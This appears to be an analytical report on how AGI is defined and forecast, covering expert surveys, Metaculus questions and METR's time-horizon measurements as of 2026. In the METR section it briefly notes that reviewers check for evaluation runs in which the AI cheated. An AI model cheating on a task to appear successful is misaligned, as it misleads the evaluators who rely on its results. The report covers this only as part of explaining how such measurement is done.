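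Today's best AI systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others because their abilities are uneven. Toner thinks the differences between definitions might never have mattered if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, because a system would then have met all of them at about the same time. Toner points to serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people still thought it was at least ten years away. Three people can now discuss AGI without noticing that one means a 2025 chatbot with web search, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works like a brain.

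The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to a region with vague borders that people are driving towards. Someone driving from New York to the Midwest doesn't need to know exactly where the Midwest begins until they are nearly there. The comparison suggests that AGI was always a coherent idea, because a region can be real without having exact borders.

Almost everyone would apply the term "AGI" to a machine that could match the best people at everything people do. But forecasters want the date on which AI first qualifies as AGI, and people can disagree about that date by many years.

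### Whether any threshold matters

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that even an agreed definition wouldn't make AGI a useful milestone, because no level of capability will bring a sudden change in AI's effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb quickly affected the war and world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the arrival of AGI to be obvious or to have immediate effects.

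One reason is that they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. Another is that they distinguish capability from power, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more powerful. Writing code is a capability, but people decide whether a model may order materials, direct experiments or give instructions to staff.

They also find a serious flaw in each kind of definition:

- **Effects on the world:** Nobody can test these in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor put OpenAI's charter in this group, because whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on what people let it do. An AI can't fully replace a medical researcher, for example, if nobody allows it to run large experiments on patients.
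- **Inner workings:** Researchers can't easily observe whether a system understands causes or plans as people do.
- **Test scores:** Companies can train a system to do well on the tests without making it useful.

The first objection is a little too strong. Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index tested models on real work, and the results were very informative even though the tests left out much of what employees do.

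Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. That alone wouldn't stop it from being a milestone. People forecast recessions even though a committee of American economists usually announces them months after they begin. But the committee has established criteria for a recession, and there are no criteria for AGI that most people accept.

The claim that no threshold matters is harder to accept for a single process such as AI research, because automating the last few per cent of the work can speed it up more than automating all the rest. If AI does 95% of the work in a project instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their usual speed, the project takes a twentieth of the time. If AI does 99%, it takes a hundredth, and if AI does everything, people's working speed no longer limits it.

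Narayanan and Kapoor think other bottlenecks would remain, such as the cost of computing, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. But they accept that they could be wrong, that recursive self-improvement might have some sudden effects, and that the world needs early warning of it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this risk, because AGI could exist without recursive self-improvement, and vice versa. This is a good argument against forecasting AGI, but it also supports forecasting automated AI research.

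They were wrong on a smaller point when they wrote in May 2025 that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. It would have had implications for Microsoft until April 2026, when the company's agreement with OpenAI dropped its AGI terms.

### The claims of September 2026

Brockman's announcement of the "AGI era" shows how little such a declaration now commits a company to. When a reporter asked whether it was a formal declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"). He was more direct in the Stratechery interview, which the AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web (2026) noted that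 OpenAI's official account didn't use the term.

Huang's statement that AGI had arrived was a reply to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", and Huang added that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Huang had already made it by March, more than five months before Astra came out (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). He gave no test for AGI in September, so it is unclear what he thought Astra had added.

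Investors barely reacted. Roytburg reports economists' view that expecting explosive growth soon should raise real interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The weak reaction fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a declaration of AGI changes nothing, but it could also mean that investors didn't believe Huang or had already taken Astra's abilities into account.

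Two Australian researchers rejected Brockman's claim for different reasons in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He therefore treats AGI as a definite standard that Astra doesn't meet. Rebecca Johnson argued that no definition or measurement of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. If she is right, denying that AGI has arrived is nearly as hard to support as claiming that it has.

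Huxiu treats the disagreement as evidence that AGI isn't here, because the arguments should stop once AI has crossed the threshold. But if the threshold is vague, people could keep arguing about the word long after AI had passed most of the proposed tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test for AGI and noted that the problem predates today's models. A survey at its 2020 conference had already reviewed seven proposals.

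The table below combines some of the AGI Society's findings with other evidence about Astra.

| Proposed test | What an AI must do | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse as a person would | Comes from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain by its design | Comes from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Nearly perfect in the adapted setup, but not in the standard one |
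| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | The model alone can't take it, because it requires a robot |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | Score 100 | No published score |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Succeed at eight or more | Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any |

ARC-AGI-3 is the only test here that Astra itself has come close to passing, and ARC Prize says that passing it wouldn't prove AGI. The AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier models, rather than from tests of Astra, for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. This is reasonable if newer models keep the older ones' abilities. The AGI Society also says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed aspects of general intelligence.

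OpenAI's other published scores include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the AI works through typed commands. These scores can't be averaged into a measure of AGI, since a lower score may only mean that the test is harder. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers think heavy prompt optimisation contributed a lot to Astra's record scores.

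The required reliability matters too. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes at 80%. Someone who wants to delegate a day's work as they would to a colleague could easily reach a different conclusion from someone who can discard half the results.

Another difficulty is deciding which system to credit. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found the proof and Astra then helped put it into a form a computer could check. OpenAI's systems therefore had abilities between them that Astra hadn't shown alone, which matters for any definition of AGI that requires one general system.

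### The ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on odds of 10 to 1 and a list of ten tasks. According to the AGI Society, both men treat success at eight or more of the tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and explaining the characters' motives. Others are professional work, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases. A few are far beyond most people, including writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

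When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post reprinted in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may have been too harsh even then. One of the tasks is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and Astra helped do this for the Navier–Stokes proof. But the task requires AI to do this for arbitrary proofs, and one success doesn't show that it can.

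Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The consultancy also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he helped write the Hendrycks definition but answered Huang with the ten tasks. The first criticism is fair, because very few people could write a Pulitzer-worthy book, let alone do eight of the ten tasks. The second is weaker, because Marcus made the bet almost a year before the Hendrycks definition came out, so he didn't invent a harder test after seeing Astra's results. Still, he has backed two standards that an AI could meet years apart. Forrester has its own standard, "competent AGI", and thinks Astra meets it.

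### The case that AGI is already here

The best argument that AGI has arrived treats breadth and skill as separate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, because predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of nearly everything people write about. By this definition, AGI arrived with those models, and later ones have only become more skilled.

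Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, made a similar case in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Turing cycles* (2026), they argue that Alan Turing would have accepted today's AI as intelligent, and that the best systems aren't limited to one kind of problem. *Turing cycles* objects that they use the terms "general intelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably, and that the question itself is a bigger problem than their answer.

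*AGI is Here* makes the more modest claim that current models are "minimum viable AGI". It accepts that most people expected more from AGI, including continual learning, a full range of senses and robot bodies, but considers the models just general enough to count. Dean Ball made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.5.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they think was always central to the idea of AGI. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra accepts that companies have built things that are "pretty general and pretty intelligent", but thinks AI still has trouble learning on the job and remembering flexibly over long periods. In her view, this explains why it can beat experts at a single well-defined task but fail at a long, open-ended project.

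Todd wrote in early 2026 that AI didn't meet any of the four most prominent definitions of AGI, because it was still worse than almost everyone at some things. One example was managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. People often respond that the models are clever enough and only need better software around them. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and that if AGI requires software nobody has built, it doesn't exist yet.

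Some of Todd's examples are out of date. He cited failures at simple web navigation, but Brockman says Astra moves through web pages "often at superhuman speed". Todd's point about long projects has held up better. For example, Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly, and lost $62,000 in four months.

The two sides mostly agree about what AI can do. Toner agrees with Agüera y Arcas that language models have been general in a meaningful way since at least 2022, but concludes that the term AGI should have been retired then. Todd has a practical reason for not saying that AGI is here. People who hear that it has arrived, and see that life is much the same, may decide that AGI was never a big deal and be unprepared for much more capable systems. He also thinks the human level matters because AI remains a tool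 until it can do almost everything people do, when it becomes more like a huge number of extra workers. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that change to happen gradually and at different times in different industries.

### What the critics would forecast instead

Toner thinks people use "AGI" to predict either that AI still has a long way to go or that life will at some point become very different. For the first prediction, she suggests "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than people in most or all ways. She admits that this term is also vague but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away to be a useful direction. It may not stay useful for long. Agüera y Arcas says many people already use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, so the meanings of the two terms overlap.

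For the second, Toner would name a specific event and explain why it would matter. Her four examples vary a lot in clarity.

| Replacement | Why it would matter | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI might start to improve very quickly | How well research must go without people |
| AI as adaptable as people | Many people might lose their jobs for good | Whether to count practice, time or money |
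| Self-sufficient AI | AI would no longer need people | How to check without removing the people |
| AI that is conscious or has moral status | People should treat it very differently | How anyone could tell |

"AI as adaptable as people" is very close to Chollet's definition of AGI, so using it as a milestone would bring back the arguments about ARC-AGI-3. The last milestone is probably even harder to test for than AGI, though Toner is right that it would be important.

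Todd's replacements for AGI include AI that can automate coding, AI research or scientific research, and AI that can do most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled person costs. The last is roughly OpenAI's definition of AGI without physical work and with a cost limit. It is clearer than OpenAI's definition but has the same problem with the word "most". For AI research, Todd suggests a test that amounts to Cotra's parity threshold.

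Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on helping AI spread productively and safely, and businesses to run careful experiments before they adopt it. That advice is reasonable if they are right that change will be gradual, but they don't offer another threshold whose arrival forecasters could predict.

Most of the replacements are still vague, but they are usually easier to make precise than AGI. At least under Cotra's definition of fully automated AI research, anyone who dislikes her 25% limit on the slowdown can choose 10% instead. Defining AGI is more like defining athleticism, which requires deciding how much running matters compared with lifting weights. People disagree about which abilities count towards AGI as well as how good they must be.

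Forecasters could also keep the term "AGI" and always attach a definition. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, in *Position*, want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, but they think contested ideas cause problems only when people ignore the disagreement. A forecast of "AGI by the Hendrycks definition" is no vaguer than forecasts that use most of the replacement terms. Others may repeat the date without the definition, but newer terms such as "automated research intern" don't prevent that either.

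## How much the wording of the milestone moves the forecast

In surveys of experts, changing the wording of a milestone can move the median forecast by decades, even when both wordings seem to describe the same event. Each forecast therefore needs to state the definition it uses.

### Every task or every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question, which 1,714 people answered, was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another, which 774 people answered, was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both questions came with instructions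 to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues had asked much the same questions in 2016 and 2022. The table gives the year by which each event had a 50% chance of happening, according to respondents as a group.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
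| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues got these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Each date is therefore the year when the average probability reaches 50%, which can differ from the median of the years when each person's own curve reaches 50%.

The two forecasts are also in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 69 years later.

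Sarma and colleagues write that the labour estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". That would explain a long gap, but it contradicts the survey's instruction to ignore adoption. Some respondents may have answered as if the question were about adoption anyway, because "automation of labor" suggests jobs being automated in practice.

The order of the questions may have mattered too. Before people estimated when full automation would happen, they estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Someone who has just named midwives, for example, may date full automation by when machines could replace midwives, while someone asked about "every task" without those earlier questions may think of a fairly typical task.

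Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. A respondent who expected a world war could therefore have given a later date for full automation, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation is much smaller at lower probabilities than at the median. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. The choice of question therefore matters less for estimating how soon the event might plausibly happen than for estimating the median date.

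The forecast also depended heavily on the form of the answer, even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

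Other surveys use the same name for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, and participants in the group's previous forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030. The definition leaves out physical work, which probably makes the date earlier. But people who volunteer to forecast AI may also expect faster progress than most researchers do, so the wording may not account for all of the difference from 2047.

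### Metaculus's two kinds of general AI

Metaculus's questions about the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI system, often called weak and strong AGI, each list four tests that a single system must pass. They don't use broad phrases like "every task".

| Kind of test | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
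| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Average 90% on exam-style questions in many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, using images of the exam pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

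In a *Turing test*, judges talk with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. A *Winograd schema* is a sentence that takes common sense to interpret. In "The cat couldn't get through the gap because it was too narrow", for example, the reader has to work out that "it" means the gap.

The weak question has been open since January 2020, when Anthony (2020) posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick argued in February 2026 that AI had already passed three of the question's four tests. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the mathematics exam, which left only the Atari game.

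The same system has to pass all four tests, so a system that passed only the remaining one would not suffice. This may be a small obstacle, since newer models can presumably do what older ones did. The conversation test is more open to dispute. Judges in past Loebner contests asked chatbots Winograd questions, and Metaculus's administrators took this into account when they interpreted the condition, so fooling people in casual conversation might not be enough to pass.

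If Mollick is right, the weak question now depends mostly on whether a system can play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game from 1984. The best models have done extremely well at the unfamiliar puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, but *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires well-timed jumps. The milestone could also be late because nobody runs the test, since the question is when a qualifying system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced".

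The strong question can count as answered in any of three ways: a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system can meet the conditions, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The wording has also changed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copied an older version for its own prediction market, which requires an average of 90% on the knowledge test and at least 75% in every subject. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. A system that scores below 75% in one subject could therefore fail the older version and pass the newer one, so forecasts made under the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

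The forecast dates have moved at very different speeds.

| When people forecast | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The weak median moved by only about six weeks during a year in which AI improved greatly. That makes sense if one old game is the last requirement left to meet, because better performance on everything else would no longer affect the date. The strong median moved by more than two and a half years. Metaculus still gives a wide range for strong AGI, from March 2028 to October 2036.

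### The effect of a robotics condition

The model car, the only physical task in either question, may not account for the whole three-year gap, because the strong question also has a much harder Turing test. To isolate the effect of the car, Metaculus would have to ask the same people for a date with and without that task.

On a third question, Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak AGI median gives January 2030, ten months before the median for strong AGI. It would be strange for a superintelligent AI to fail a knowledge test or a programming interview, but it might well not have a robot that could build the car. The robot task may therefore be pushing the strong AGI forecast later. This is weak evidence, because medians can't strictly be added, and about 360 people answered the superintelligence question, compared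 with about 1,900 for strong AGI.

A milestone that requires robotics can still have an earlier forecast date than one that doesn't. For robotics, the strong question requires only one successful demonstration with one kit. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work, yet its median date is about twenty years later than the strong question's, because AI has to beat most professionals in every non-physical occupation. Requiring robots that could do the work of any plumber, nurse or builder would presumably delay the forecast much more than requiring one that can assemble a toy.

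### Waiting for the last condition

A milestone with four conditions is reached only when the last one is met. People can easily underestimate how much later that is than when a typical condition is met.

If the conditions are independent, the chance that a system has met all of them by a given date is the four separate chances multiplied together:

P(all four) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If a milestone has four independent requirements and each has a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For an even chance of meeting all four, each would need a chance of about 84%, because 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5.

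Suppose each unmet condition independently has a 16% chance of being met each year. The median would be four years for each condition but 10.6 years for all four together. A forecaster who answered "four years" because each condition seemed about four years away would underestimate the median by more than six years.

The conditions are correlated, because a better model is likely to be better at conversation, exams and programming. If a single breakthrough would satisfy all four conditions, the median for the whole set would be four years. Most real questions fall between that case and full independence, and a condition that depends on separate technology, such as a robot's hands, moves the forecast towards the later date that independence gives.

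The same reasoning applies to definitions that don't look like lists. "Every task", "all occupations" and "virtually all cognitive tasks" are in effect lists of thousands of conditions, and each definition is met only when AI can do the item that takes longest to automate. A definition based on "most" tasks is met once AI can do more than half of them. This may partly explain why full automation of labour seems so remote, particularly to people who have just been thinking about the last occupation to be automated.

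### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and "superforecasters", whom the organisers chose mainly for their accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reported that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so their answers are probably more careful than those in most surveys.

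The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. The widely quoted expert median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The Institute first asked how likely that was, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when AGI would arrive on that assumption, and the answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

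Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% at around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions, but 2050 is probably about seven years too early as the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance.

The question also asks when more than half the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. Similar wording has caused confusion before. The panel's first report originally presented 23% as the experts' probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario. The Institute corrected the report after critics complained.

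The panel's forecasts varied greatly with the milestone, even within the same survey. The experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, twenty years before they expected AGI. They also rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, they gave level 9 or 10 a 35% chance.

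Level 9 is close to Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI. The experts therefore seem to think transformative AI is more likely by 2040 than AGI, which has only about a 20% chance by 2039 on the figures above. Karnofsky had this order in mind when he made his definition less restrictive than AGI. The comparison is rough, because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, but this panel's "AGI date" is clearly a poor guide to when its members expect enormous effects.

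### When everyone has the same question

The panel also forecast whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81% or more, and a quarter put it at 30% or less. The top tenth said at least 95% and the bottom tenth at most 10%. Different definitions can't explain much of that spread, because this question leaves far less room for interpretation than one about AGI.

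In September 2026, fourteen years before the deadline, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. An earlier survey of AI researchers was less accurate than the panel's forecast. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind, which was 28 years too late (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd, who is on the expert panel, had given a Millennium Prize solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

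The panel also underestimated the pace of change on some other precise questions. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that AI would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measured one of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July.

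These errors suggest that the panel's AGI date may be too late. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so they may have underestimated the models while being roughly right about how slowly the economy would respond. The AGI definition is about work, where progress could be faster than forecast, as it was for the models, or close to the forecast, as it was for the economy.

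### Successive milestones in one model

Comparing forecasts from different groups mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of who answered. The AI Futures Project avoids this by having each of its forecasters use one model for several milestones. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automated coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

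Their medians for TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier. TED-AI should come no sooner than the automated coder, since programming is one of those tasks. Because both forecasts moved by about the same amount, the expected gap between the milestones hardly changed. A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

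One of Kokotajlo's reasons for the April change shows that a milestone can become easier to reach without its definition changing. The model uses METR's time horizon at 80% reliability as a measurable stand-in for "automated coder". Kokotajlo had assumed that AI would need a horizon of three years of human work. After seeing how good Claude Opus 4.6 was, he reduced that to one year.

A three-year time horizon is about 1.6 doublings longer than a one-year horizon. Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every four months, so lowering the requirement from three years to one makes his date a little over six months earlier, which is about a third of the total change. This calculation leaves out other parts of the model, but it suggests that a good deal of the revision came from a judgement about what the milestone requires. The rest came from new data and a faster estimated trend.

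### Short forecasts and real disagreement

Some milestones are forecast only a year or two apart, far less than the 69-year gap in the researchers' survey. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that these small differences matter most to people who expect powerful AI soon, because a change of definition can "easily double or triple" a forecast of a few years.

In April 2026, for example, she expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research, the ability to make some progress without people, within a couple of years. She thought parity, when losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, could take another couple of years, and supremacy, when people only get in the way, one more. A company preparing for "automated AI research" would therefore have about five years if it meant supremacy, but only about two if it meant adequacy. The wording would matter less to someone who expected adequacy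 in thirty years, because the same three extra years would lengthen that forecast by only a tenth.

Clearer definitions won't make everyone agree, though. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that much of it remains when people share the same definition and information. They note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, use the same model and the same definition of an automated coder, but their dates are two years apart.

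Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't yet show whose timelines to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference could be due to chance.

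## How far AI research is automated now, and how well that is measured

Forecasts of fully automated AI research depend partly on how much of the work AI already does. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and finishes a growing share of research tasks without help, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. It is much harder to tell how close this is to full automation, because tests, the companies' own records and attempts to measure how much faster researchers work with AI each miss something important.

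### How METR builds a time horizon

The best-known test result is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR has a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that shows how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

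P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon, for example, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points give a k of about 0.8. The same curve would put the horizon at about nine minutes for 90% success and half a minute for 99%. The last number is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure. But it suggests that someone could safely delegate very little work if a single mistake would do serious damage.

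A 50% horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who learned to recognise the tasks at which it always succeeds could hand those over with some confidence.

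### Measuring very long tasks

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. More recently it has doubled about every four. By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

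The range is wide partly because there were few long tasks and partly because it is expensive to pay experts to spend days on a test. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

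That is far above Huxiu's September figure for Astra. Huxiu may have attached old numbers to a new model. Its 12 hours at 50% success matches Cotra's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and its 70 minutes at 80% matches the time horizon that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gave for the leading model of early 2026.

Time horizons are much longer at a 50% success rate than at 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was more than five times its 80% horizon. In the spring of 2026, the longest horizons METR had measured were about three hours at 80% and at least 16 hours at 50%.

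The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed a lot. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes tasks that some people fail look shorter than they should. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92.

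Even a steady trend in time horizons may not mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI varies with its length. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a problem for forecasts of the automated coder based on a time horizon, such as Kokotajlo's, because the required horizon of a year is far beyond the tasks for which anyone has checked the relationship between length and difficulty.

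METR also warns against reading the time horizon as a measure of AI's ability to do whole jobs. The professionals it times are new to each task, and someone who already knows the code would usually be faster. The original tasks are cleaner than most office work, with full instructions and a definite right answer. AI does worse when a task is messy and, according to the November update, when it needs judgement. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

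### Tests of research engineering

Some of METR's tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which AI agents and people try to get the highest score they can in a fixed time. In METR's original 2024 results, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the AI. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern is a good reason to check how much time a test allowed before concluding that AI beats researchers.

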